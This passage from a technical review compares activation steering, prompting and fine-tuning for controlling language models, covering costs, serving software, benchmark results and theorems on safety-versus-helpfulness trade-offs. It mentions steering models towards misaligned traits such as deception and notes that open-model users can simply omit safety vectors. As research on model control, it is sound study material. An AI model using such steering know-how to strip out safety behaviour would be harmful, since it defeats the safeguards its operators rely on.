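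| 100-token prompt | Under 1 KB of text, plus 52 MB of cache in use | None | None | 52 million |

### Why a short prompt is cheap enough

By these figures, the prompt takes 6,400 times as much memory and arithmetic as the steering vector. Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that this is no real advantage for steering. Wu was also the lead author of AxBench, in which prompting beat every steering method.

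The argument is that the memory and computation a prompt uses should be compared with the total for the whole conversation, which now often runs to thousands of tokens. In the example, a 100-token prompt takes up 2.5% of the key-value cache and about 0.3% of the arithmetic when the context is 4,000 tokens long. At 16,000 tokens, those shares fall to 0.6% and about 0.2%. Replacing the prompt with a vector would save almost all of this, but the saving would be a small part of the total. Wu's estimates for arithmetic are lower because they count the keys and values of only one attention head, but the conclusion still holds when all the heads are counted.

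The prompt's cache stays at 52 MB as the conversation grows, so its share of the total shrinks. A server with 100 open conversations would need 5.2 GB if it kept a separate copy for each, though serving software can often keep one copy of a shared prompt for all of them. Steering saves more when it replaces a long prompt. A 4,000-token set of instructions and examples would need 2.1 GB of cache and add 2.1 billion operations to the basic 14 billion for each token, an increase of 15%.

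Wu also considers the extra files and engineering work a disadvantage of steering and LoRA. The post's case for steering is based on users being able to override a prompt more easily than a vector, not on cost.

### Serving software

Steering can slow a model noticeably even though it adds very little arithmetic. For *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering tool on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, and timed it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used all-zero vectors, which take as long to add as any others but leave the output unchanged. The table shows how much slower the model ran than on vLLM without steering.

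| What they added | Many requests, short outputs | Many requests, long outputs | One request, short outputs | One request, long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 12% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 19% | 9% | 34% | 23% |

The slowdown probably comes from the software around the addition. A GPU finishes the work for one token so quickly that the time spent issuing instructions to it matters. Serving programs save some of this time with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), CUDA graphs made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model handling one request at a time 1.26 times as fast on an H100, a high-end GPU, but only 1.03 times as fast on the slower L4. A steering tool that forces the server to turn the graphs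 off loses this speedup.

Unmodified vLLM supports LoRA but cannot change activations, according to *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026). Researchers have usually steered with Hugging Face Transformers, a library that is more flexible but much slower. In Ko and Chen's demonstration with a small Phi-3 model, a steered run took 25.1 seconds in Transformers and 2.71 seconds with their plug-in for vLLM. Without steering, vLLM took 2.67 seconds. A newer version of the plug-in, released in November 2026 and described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), builds the steering operation into the CUDA graphs.

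Steering is also harder on busy servers, which process tokens from many users in a single pass, because each user's vector must reach only that user's tokens. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in released under a UK government account, tracks which tokens belong to which request, so steered and unsteered requests can share a pass. It runs on models with up to a trillion parameters, spread over several machines. Reading activations from one layer made it about 20% slower than plain vLLM. Servers can also mix requests for different LoRAs in one pass, as long as the LoRAs haven't been merged into the model. Fully fine-tuned copies can't share a pass, because each needs its own 14 GB of weights in memory.

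With these tools, engineering is no longer a serious obstacle for a team that runs its own open model. Goodfire modified another serving program, SGLang, and steered Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning as the model generated it.

Public uses of steering are still mostly research tools and demonstrations. Neuronpedia lets anyone steer a selection of open models through a website or from their own programs. Lin released the software behind it in August 2026, and *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The finance-software company Ramp runs Steer, a public chatbot that users can make talk obsessively about any concept they choose. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes it as an experiment that earns no revenue.

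### Tuning and moving to a new model

Ramp's account shows that a developer can still have a lot of work to do after computing a vector. The team computed each vector from about 70 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one about tracking receipts and a matching one about tracking workouts. They began with Qwen 2.5 7B, chose three steering strengths that worked for the concept "Ramp", and reused them for every other concept. But a strength that gently moved the model towards expense management could make it incoherent when used for 17th-century Dutch painting. When steered too hard towards pizza, the model switched to Chinese mid-response.

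They then moved to Gemma 3 27B, which was more stable but needed new steering layers and strengths. To find them, they tested eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model judge all 1,280 responses. Steering five layers spaced through the middle of the model broke no responses, even at 0.75, the highest strength tested. Steering a block of 12 late layers at 0.55 broke 83% of responses, and steering 19 middle-to-late layers at the same strength broke all of them.

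A search like this can easily use more compute than making the vectors. If the sentences averaged 10 tokens and the responses 200, the model would process 5,600 tokens to compute vectors for four concepts and generate 256,000 tokens to tune them, about 46 times as many, not counting the judge's work.

Changing a steering vector's strength can also change which task it steers towards. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He built these vectors to show that such effects are possible, so ordinary ones may be more predictable. Still, a developer who has tested one strength can't safely assume that a higher one will produce more of the same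 effect.

Fine-tuning has its own settings to tune, including the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the mix of examples and, for LoRA, the rank. Each trial requires another training run, whereas a developer can try a new steering strength immediately. Trying a new prompt is just as quick and doesn't require choosing a layer.

A developer who switches to a different model needs a new steering vector or LoRA. Qwen 2.5 7B has activations of 3,584 numbers and Gemma 3 27B has 5,376, so a vector made for one wouldn't fit the other. The developer can reuse the training examples or contrasting pairs, but has to repeat the training or the search. A prompt needs retesting and perhaps some rewording.

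This matters to companies that change models often. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* reports that the company's customers would rather iterate quickly on prompts and switch to newer models fast than invest in fine-tuning. Goodfire was promoting steering as an equally quick alternative. Steering may be as quick once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder for the new model and found good settings, but Ramp's experience suggests that this preparation takes a while.

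### Access

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a provider that will train the model on a customer's examples. Steering requires the ability to change the model's activations while it runs. Companies that offer closed models can do this, but their customers usually cannot.

Some hosts of open models accept a LoRA from a customer but offer no way to add a steering vector. A developer can sometimes get round this by writing the vector as a LoRA of rank 1. Suppose that nearly all inputs *x* to a layer have the same projection *c* on some direction *a*. The weight change

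$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{c}\,v\,a^{\top}$$

then adds α*v*(*a*·*x*)/*c*, which is approximately α*v* for every input. No training is necessary, but the developer has to run the open model elsewhere first to find *a* and *c*.

### Reversibility and an overall rating

Ostermann and colleagues rate the methods on eight criteria, drawing on earlier papers and running no new experiments. One criterion is reversibility, which they define as how far a developer can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects. A plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the property, a minus means papers regularly report it as a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or task-dependent.

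| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Difference-in-means steering | Trained steering | Sparse-autoencoder steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization to new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
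| Composability (combining changes) | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The paper calls its ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and some are open to question. For example, LoRA gets a plus for composability, although the main text says that combining several LoRAs cleanly is challenging.

Full fine-tuning gets a minus for reversibility because it overwrites the weights, though a developer who has kept the original 14 GB can load it again. Steering and an unmerged LoRA are faster to undo, because a server can turn either one on for one request and off for the next. It can also adjust their strength between requests. Ko and colleagues similarly argue that steering can correct a model in service without taking it down for retraining.

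Turning steering off partway through a conversation leaves behind the text that the steered model wrote and the cached keys and values that later layers computed from the steered activations. The server can recompute the cache, but the model will still read its earlier words. The same is true of deleting a prompt. Easy reversal can also be a weakness for safety, since anyone who runs an open model can leave the vector out.

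Ostermann and colleagues' plus for the specificity of difference-in-means steering looks generous. In the result they cite, MMLU scores fell by 2% to 4%, a small loss but still a side effect. The side effects that Yang and colleagues measured also count against the rating. Low running costs are little use to a developer if the steering has to be made much weaker to keep the model coherent.

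## How well each method controls an attribute

A control method's efficacy is how strongly the model's output shows the intended attribute, usually compared with the unmodified model's output. High efficacy doesn't guarantee usable text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter model towards carrots, and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Researchers therefore also score the text's fluency and its relevance to the prompt (AxBench's instruction score).

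Many steering papers check fluency with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Repetitive text can score well on this measure, where lower is better, because it is easy to predict. In one comparison by Macocco and colleagues, a string of "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the fluent "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3. Across their experiments, perplexity had no correlation with a judge model's fluency scores. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. Unchanged perplexity alone therefore doesn't show that steering left the text fluent.

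### Scoring a response

Wu and colleagues give several examples of scored responses from AxBench. In one set, the user asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to explain natural selection, and the target concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With prompting, the model compared nature to an artist at work on a sculpture and then explained how birds' beaks evolve. The judge model gave this 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so the overall score was

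$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1.5.$$

When the researchers steered with a sparse-autoencoder feature, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the participants for their enthusiasm. This response was just as fluent and positive but less relevant, and its scores of 1, 1 and 2 gave it 1.2 overall. A trained steering vector produced a jumble of words about good times and friends. That response scored 1, 0 and 0, for an overall score of 0, although the concept was as strong as in the other two responses.

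These scores are rough. Yang and colleagues cite a check in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, about as closely as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). Macocco and colleagues, who used a different judge model, found that it agreed well with people on whether the concept was present, but less well on relevance. Their judge gave full marks to responses that merely defined a word in the request. Averaging over thousands of responses reduces random errors but wouldn't remove a bias like this one.

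### AxBench and the methods that followed

In AxBench, published in January 2025, prompting's lead over steering vectors was larger on the larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting scored about 0.71, and the best steering vector scored 0.63 at the better of two layers. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting rose to 1.07 while the best vector stayed at 0.63. Larger models follow written instructions better, so prompting improves without extra work by the developer.

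Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods. If LoReFT counts as steering instead, steering came second to prompting, with LoReFT averaging 0.74. LoRA averaged 0.62, and full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but the researchers tested full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

AxBench is also an unusual test of control because its concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", and few of them resemble a tone or a persona. The model has to work each concept into answers to unrelated questions, so some loss of relevance is hard to avoid. A formal tone doesn't pull an answer off topic in this way. Another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, so the prompts were more elaborate than a single fixed sentence. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept,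 chose the one that did best on half of the test instructions, and reported its results on the other half. Increasing the strength lowered relevance for every steering method.

By July 2025, newer steering methods had narrowed the gap but still lagged behind prompting, according to *On representation steering*. Sparse autoencoders had done especially badly in AxBench, averaging 0.17. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the low score was partly due to how features were chosen. When they used labelled data to select and describe the features, sparse autoencoders improved greatly and came close to LoRA's score, though LoRA was well behind prompting.

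PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method that imitates prompting, compared well with prompting on AxBench and on persona steering. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to complex instructions, because a change along a single direction cannot reproduce their effects.

### Twenty-three methods on fifteen measures

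An improvement on AxBench could come with damage that its three scores don't detect. Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope to look for such damage. They compared 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the two AxBench models, using 500 concepts. One of the 15 measures is the concept score. Eleven cover side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, maths and IFEval
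- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- attack success rate and false refusal rate

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters. To save computing time, the researchers used 50 concepts for the tests that required more computation.

The composite side effect is the average of all eleven side effects, each expressed as a fraction of its measure's full range. A composite of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges. Efficacy and side effects generally both increased with steering strength. Methods that learned from a training objective usually had a better trade-off between the two than methods that computed a direction from averages.

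A-PSR, the version of PSR that acts at every layer, had the strongest results. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR also beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, but it had greater side effects than prompting, as did every other steering method with higher efficacy than prompting.

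Prompting is not necessarily the best choice for everyone. A developer who needs a very strong effect might accept the additional damage from A-PSR. The result also depends on how much each side effect matters, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. In 99.8% of cases on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one, no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. Those figures fell to 89% and 92% when the weights put most of the emphasis on a few measures. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering or fine-tuning method that suits them better than prompting.

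The next table shows part of the trade-off for five methods. Concept gain and relevance loss are changes from the unmodified model, each on a scale with a range of 2. Retention is the share of the improvement in AxBench's overall score that remained when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept gain (2B) | Relevance loss (2B) | Retention (2B) | Concept gain (9B) | Relevance loss (9B) | Retention (9B) |
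|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% | 1.08 | 0.04 | 95% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.19 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.86 | 0.53 | 83% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% | 1.41 | 0.20 | 96% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 88% |

Most rows cover 50 concepts that suit ordinary text, which is why A-PSR's gains differ from those above. The row for full fine-tuning covers only 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, so it is much less reliable. The test of LoRA was also fairly weak, because it used rank 4, trained one matrix in each of four layers, and included only the 72 training examples that contained the concept.

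On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 0.35 points more than prompting did, but it reduced relevance by more than four times as much. It still improved the overall score more (0.95 against 0.84). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is most sensitive to the lowest one. When the concept is unrelated to the question, the lowest is usually the concept score, so the overall score can rise while relevance falls.

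Another weakness of difference-in-means steering is that, on the smaller model, it harmed answers more in the other languages than in English. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, while the concept gain stayed about the same.

### How much data each method needs

Yang and colleagues also trained the methods on as few as 6 examples per concept, compared with 144 in the main tests. Difference in means and HyperSteer, which generates vectors from descriptions, kept a relatively large share of their full effect with few examples. A-PSR, LoRA and some other trained methods needed more examples. HyperSteer learns from all its concepts together, which probably helps when there are few examples of each.

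However, keeping a large share of a small effect is of little use. A separate test trained each method on 24 examples per concept, five times with different samples. The table shows the average improvement in overall score.

| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no training examples) | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.32 |
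| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A-PSR did best of the trained methods, though it was still some way short of its full performance. It has an advantage here because it learns from a model following a written prompt, so it benefits from the prompt as well as the examples. The choice of examples made a moderate difference. On the smaller model, the standard deviation between samples was 0.12 for A-PSR, 0.10 for LoRA and 0.16 for full fine-tuning.

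Wu and colleagues trained their own steering method, ReFT-r1, on between 6 and 144 examples for each of ten concepts, and its performance levelled off before the number of examples reached 144. Generating even the full set cost less than one cent per concept, so the cost of data is little reason to choose one method over another for concepts this simple.

### Which attributes respond to steering

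Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested behaviours closer to what a developer might want. They made difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours and used them to steer Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. For comparison, they prompted the model with a one-line description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the responses showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
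|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering seems to be good at changing a model's general disposition but bad at bringing out specific knowledge. A steering vector might make the model sound more like a scientist without making it mention the discovery of radium. Results for formatting habits were mixed. Steering reliably produced double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

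As the steering strength increased from 1 to 20, trait scores rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Relevance and coherence declined throughout, perhaps because the later layers received activations increasingly unlike those in training.

The experiment on steering strength casts doubt on the ranking in the table. In that experiment, stock personas and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the poor result for public figures was the same in both. Steering also damaged the responses in ways that the trait scores don't measure. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include settings that a developer would have rejected.

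Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well a vector worked and how far apart the two sets of examples behind it were (a correlation of −0.05), so that distance does not help a developer predict which vectors will work before testing them. Collecting more examples was more useful. For a vegan persona, vectors built from larger datasets could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent, probably because averaging over more examples removed more of the noise.

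In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences and tuned the layer and strength of each one on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked well on both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. It worked badly on both for rhymes, screenplays, tweets and third-person narration. The researchers suggest that steering suits behaviors that models already have and that affect the whole text. A rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but a constant vector is applied with equal strength to every token. Emojis were easy to produce only in Qwen, and words that imitate sounds only in Llama.

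A vector that worked well on short questions could fail in real writing tasks. Subbiah and colleagues computed and tuned the vectors on requests such as describing the benefits of exercise, then used them to write emails and summarize documents. Many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries, while the tweet style became stronger. A different judge model scored the writing tasks on a different scale, so the scoring may explain some of the change. Even so, a developer should tune a vector on the task it will be used for.

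### Combining several vectors

Users often want several attributes at once, such as a formal tone with short sentences. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two steering vectors. One method made the second vector perpendicular to the first and added both. Another applied the vectors at different layers. A third averaged them at their tuned strengths, and a fourth scaled both to length 1, averaged them, and multiplied the result by one shared strength. The table shows how far the average trait score fell compared with using each vector alone, and how coherent the text was. Both use a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers aimed for a coherence of at least 75.

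| How they combined the vectors | Fall in trait score (Qwen) | Coherence (Qwen) | Fall in trait score (Llama) | Coherence (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, then added | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

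Every method weakened the traits, and only the equal-length averages kept the text coherent. Whenever two vectors work best at different layers, the first and third methods are the same as the second.

Part of the weakening is simple arithmetic. For *n* vectors, the equal-length method adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat{v}_j,$$

where each *v̂<sub>j</sub>* has length 1. The researchers used α = 8 for Llama at layer 20. With two vectors, each therefore had a strength of 4, and with four vectors each had a strength of 2. If the vectors are perpendicular, the length of the total change also falls, from 5.7 to 4. This fits what happened when the researchers combined up to four vectors on the writing tasks. With the equal-length methods, coherence improved as they added vectors, while the traits became weaker. By four vectors, most methods showed no trace of the traits or scored below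 zero, on a scale from −2 to 2.

Raising α would restore the strength of each vector but also make the total change larger, and the text might become incoherent again. Subbiah and colleagues expect that a developer would have to retune α for each number of traits. Adding weight changes together is an alternative, though that can damage other abilities too. A prompt can list all the preferences, and the model can work out how to combine them.

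### Instruction-tuned models and removing an attribute

Chatbots are instruction-tuned, which means they have been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Macocco and colleagues found that steering works much less well on instruction-tuned models than on base models. They took both versions of four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tried to make them write about 60 everyday concepts, including carrots, golf and kidneys, in response to short, open requests such as "Tell a story". They compared prompting and LoRA with three steering methods, including difference in means.

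In the base models, steering could introduce the concept, but it often made the text much less fluent and relevant. In the instruction-tuned versions, steering barely raised the concept scores, and the models kept writing fluent, relevant answers that looked mostly the same as those without steering. Prompting and LoRA were better at introducing concepts and did less harm to the text.

A-PSR had a large effect on the Gemma models in SteerScope, which were also instruction-tuned, so such models don't resist every kind of steering. Difference in means had a much smaller effect, which is consistent with the carrot experiments. The almost unchanged text also suggests that the steering was too weak for these models. A higher strength might have produced more of the concept, but with worse side effects. A vector that works on a base model needs to be tested again on the chatbot version.

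The effect of model size is unclear. Macocco and colleagues found that steering was less effective on larger Qwen models, while prompting was more effective. But Yang and colleagues found that both A-PSR and difference in means produced larger concept gains on a 9-billion-parameter model than on a 2-billion-parameter one.

Steering did better at removing an attribute. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic language, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or LoRA did. Steering still had some effect on the instruction-tuned models. The training data may have favoured steering, which used both toxic and harmless examples, while LoRA was trained only on harmless continuations of toxic prompts. Toxicity was also the only attribute they tried to remove. In tests by Perin and colleagues, weight edits suppressed traits more strongly than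 steering did.

### The value of adjustable strength

The best remaining argument for using steering to control attributes is that a developer can adjust the strength continuously, up to very strong effects. For example, a writing assistant could offer a formality slider that changes the steering strength α. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "extremely" formal text, but such words may not produce evenly spaced levels of formality.

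SteerScope's second kind of prompt shows that the effect of wording can be hard to predict. It told the model to include the concept in its answer "even if it is not related to the question". On the 9-billion-parameter model, this instruction raised the concept score by 1.45 points, compared with 1.08 for the more elaborate prompt, but lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 and lowered relevance by only 0.20, though it harmed fluency slightly more. On the smaller model, the instruction raised the concept score by only 0.77, less than the elaborate prompt did, while A-PSR raised it by 1.31. Steering can therefore have a strong effect that is difficult to get by rewording a prompt.

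This argument applies mainly to trained steering methods. At its best overall setting, difference in means produced less than half the concept gain of the elaborate prompt on both models. Steering strength also needs an upper limit, because raising it strengthens the attribute only up to a point and then weakens it.

Fine-tuning can also be adjustable, since a developer can change the strength of an unmerged LoRA. Yang and colleagues tested LoRA at only one strength but most steering methods at 14, so their results don't show whether a scaled LoRA would give the same control with fewer side effects.

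## Why more safety can mean less usefulness

Making a model safer can make it less useful in two ways. It may start refusing harmless requests, or it may answer them but get more of the answers wrong. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) study the second problem mathematically. They prove bounds on how much steering improves a model's behaviour and how much it damages unrelated answers. Together the bounds suggest that light steering can improve behaviour with little damage to unrelated answers, but that the damage becomes substantial when steering is heavy.

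### A lower limit on good behaviour

Suppose every possible answer to a request is either aligned, such as a refusal to help with a crime, or misaligned. The behaviour score *B* is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. A model that refuses 25% of the time and complies 75% has a score of −0.5. In this analysis, *r* denotes the steering strength because α has another meaning.

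Wolf and colleagues assume that steering moves the activation after the last layer by a distance λ*r*, where λ is a constant. They also assume that the movement favours aligned answers. Moving the activation changes the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and each unit of movement has to raise every aligned answer's score by at least Δ relative to every misaligned answer's. It follows that

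$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0),$$

where *B*₀ is the score without steering. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse.

In the proof, softmax exponentiates the scores, so widening the gap by Δλ*r* multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least *e*<sup>Δλ*r*</sup>. Converting the odds back into a behaviour score produces the tanh, but with Δλ*r*/2 where the theorem has Δλ*r*. The paper's own proof also ends with Δλ*r*/2. This correction doubles the strength needed to reach a given score but does not change the shape of the curve.

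### An upper limit on correct answers

The other theorem is about questions that have nothing to do with the behaviour, such as a question about medical genetics put to a model steered towards refusal. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that steering shifts the scores of the likely answers at random, with no preference for the correct one. The probability of a correct answer then satisfies

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\varepsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2\beta^2 r^2\right)}.$$

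*P*₀ is the probability without steering, and σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts per unit of movement. β depends on how those shifts average out for a particular question. ε is the total probability of the unlikely tokens that the analysis leaves out. α measures how evenly the probability of wrong answers is split between those that become more likely relative to the correct answer and those that become less likely.

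The next table shows values calculated from both formulas as stated, with *B*₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 1, *P*₀ = 0.9, α = 1, ε = 0 and ½λ²σ²β² = 0.5.

| Steering strength *r* | Behaviour score is at least | Chance of a correct answer is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The first unit of strength raises the behaviour limit by 0.92 and lowers the limit on correct answers by 0.04. The third unit raises the behaviour limit by only 0.09 and lowers the limit on correct answers by 0.13.

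The loss grows with *r*² because of the exponential in softmax. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a probability of 90% and two wrong answers have 5% each. Steering raises one wrong answer's score by 1 relative to the correct answer's and lowers the other's by 1. The first becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to the correct answer and the second 0.37 times as likely, so their combined probability rises and the correct answer falls to 85.4%. With shifts of 0.5, it would fall only to 88.9%, so doubling the shifts makes the loss about four times as large.

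On some questions, steering helps by luck because it makes every wrong answer less likely relative to the correct one. The theorem therefore holds only with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of likely answers. This probability is 80% for ten answers and 50% for a four-option exam question.

The example sets α to 1 for simplicity, but by definition α can't exceed 0.5, because it depends on the smaller of the two groups of wrong answers. With α at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the upper limit starts at 0.95, above the model's true 0.90, and drops below 0.90 only once *r* passes 1.4. So the theorem doesn't prove that light steering does any harm, but it does show that enough steering must do harm if the side effects are random.

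### Testing the assumptions

Wolf and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. They made each set of vectors from 128 contrasting pairs and added a vector at each of several layers. Across 100 harmful instructions or racist statements, the behaviour score followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength changed, and it had changed sign by a strength of 2.5. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides towards 25%, the rate for guessing. They judged the loss at a strength of 2.5 to be "still not too great". Scores on a programming test had a similar peak.

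The curves have the predicted shapes, but the researchers chose Δλ to fit the behaviour data. The fitted values ranged from 0.5 to 3, while their direct estimates from activations were between 0.1 and 0.4. With the lower values, the bound would still hold but would be of little use at a strength of 2.5.

The last activation moved in proportion to the steering strength only while the strength was small. That is a problem for the behaviour bound, which approaches a perfect score only at high strengths. In practice, more steering can also undo the benefit. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that a strength of 2.0 worked best for steering reasoning models towards safety principles. Weaker steering did little, and a strength of 2.5 lost part of the gain.

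The evidence that steering separates aligned from misaligned answers is weaker. The theorem requires a gap between every aligned answer and every misaligned one, but Wolf and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the two groups, using three harmful instructions per model. They also sorted tokens into the groups by whether the steered or the unsteered model favoured them, which guaranteed some growth in the measured distance. A less strict version of the theorem allows a few answers on the wrong side, but it holds only up to a maximum steering strength, which limits any guarantee based on it.

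To test whether steering's side effects were random, the researchers took the ten most likely answers to each MMLU question and measured how steering changed their scores relative to the correct answer's. Pooled over many questions, the changes formed a bell curve that widened in proportion to the steering strength, as random shifts would. But the pooled data don't show whether the shifts within one question are independent, which the proof requires. The accuracy curve doesn't show this either, since almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak.

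### Side effects that have a cause

Other researchers have found patterns in the damage. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered the queries in the attention blocks. A query is a vector that is compared with the key of each earlier token to determine how much attention that token gets. Adding a vector *u* with strength *r* to a query changes the score of a token with key *k* by an amount proportional to *r*(*u*·*k*). Softmax cancels out only a change that is equal for all tokens. This change differs between tokens, so attention moves from some to others.

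On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, and did so more often at higher strengths. When the researchers tried to prevent every change in attention, they also removed nearly all the effect of steering. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the steering vector that move attention from the important tokens to the unimportant ones, and only in the attention heads most prone to this. It reduced the loss of ability by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

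In terms of the theorems, SKOP makes σ much smaller and leaves Δ almost unchanged. Losing track of the important tokens could still produce errors that look random, so the result doesn't refute the assumption. But it does mean that the amount of ability lost for a given gain in safety isn't fixed. The finding covers only query steering. Steering the residual stream changes queries, keys and feed-forward blocks at once, so its effects are harder to trace.

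Xu and colleagues propose instead that training leaves a model able to handle activations only within a certain region, and that steering harms its abilities by pushing activations out of that region. Near its peak, their curve for this loss also falls with the square of the distance, so there it looks the same as the loss from random shifts. The curve fitted their measurements very closely for steering vectors, LoRA and trained weights, but it has several adjustable parameters, and they tested attributes much more than safety. If they are right, fine-tuning faces the same trade-off for the same reason.

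Researchers have also tried to predict side effects from the geometry of activation space. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* represents each behaviour by several directions, which together span a subspace, and defines the overlap of two behaviours as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

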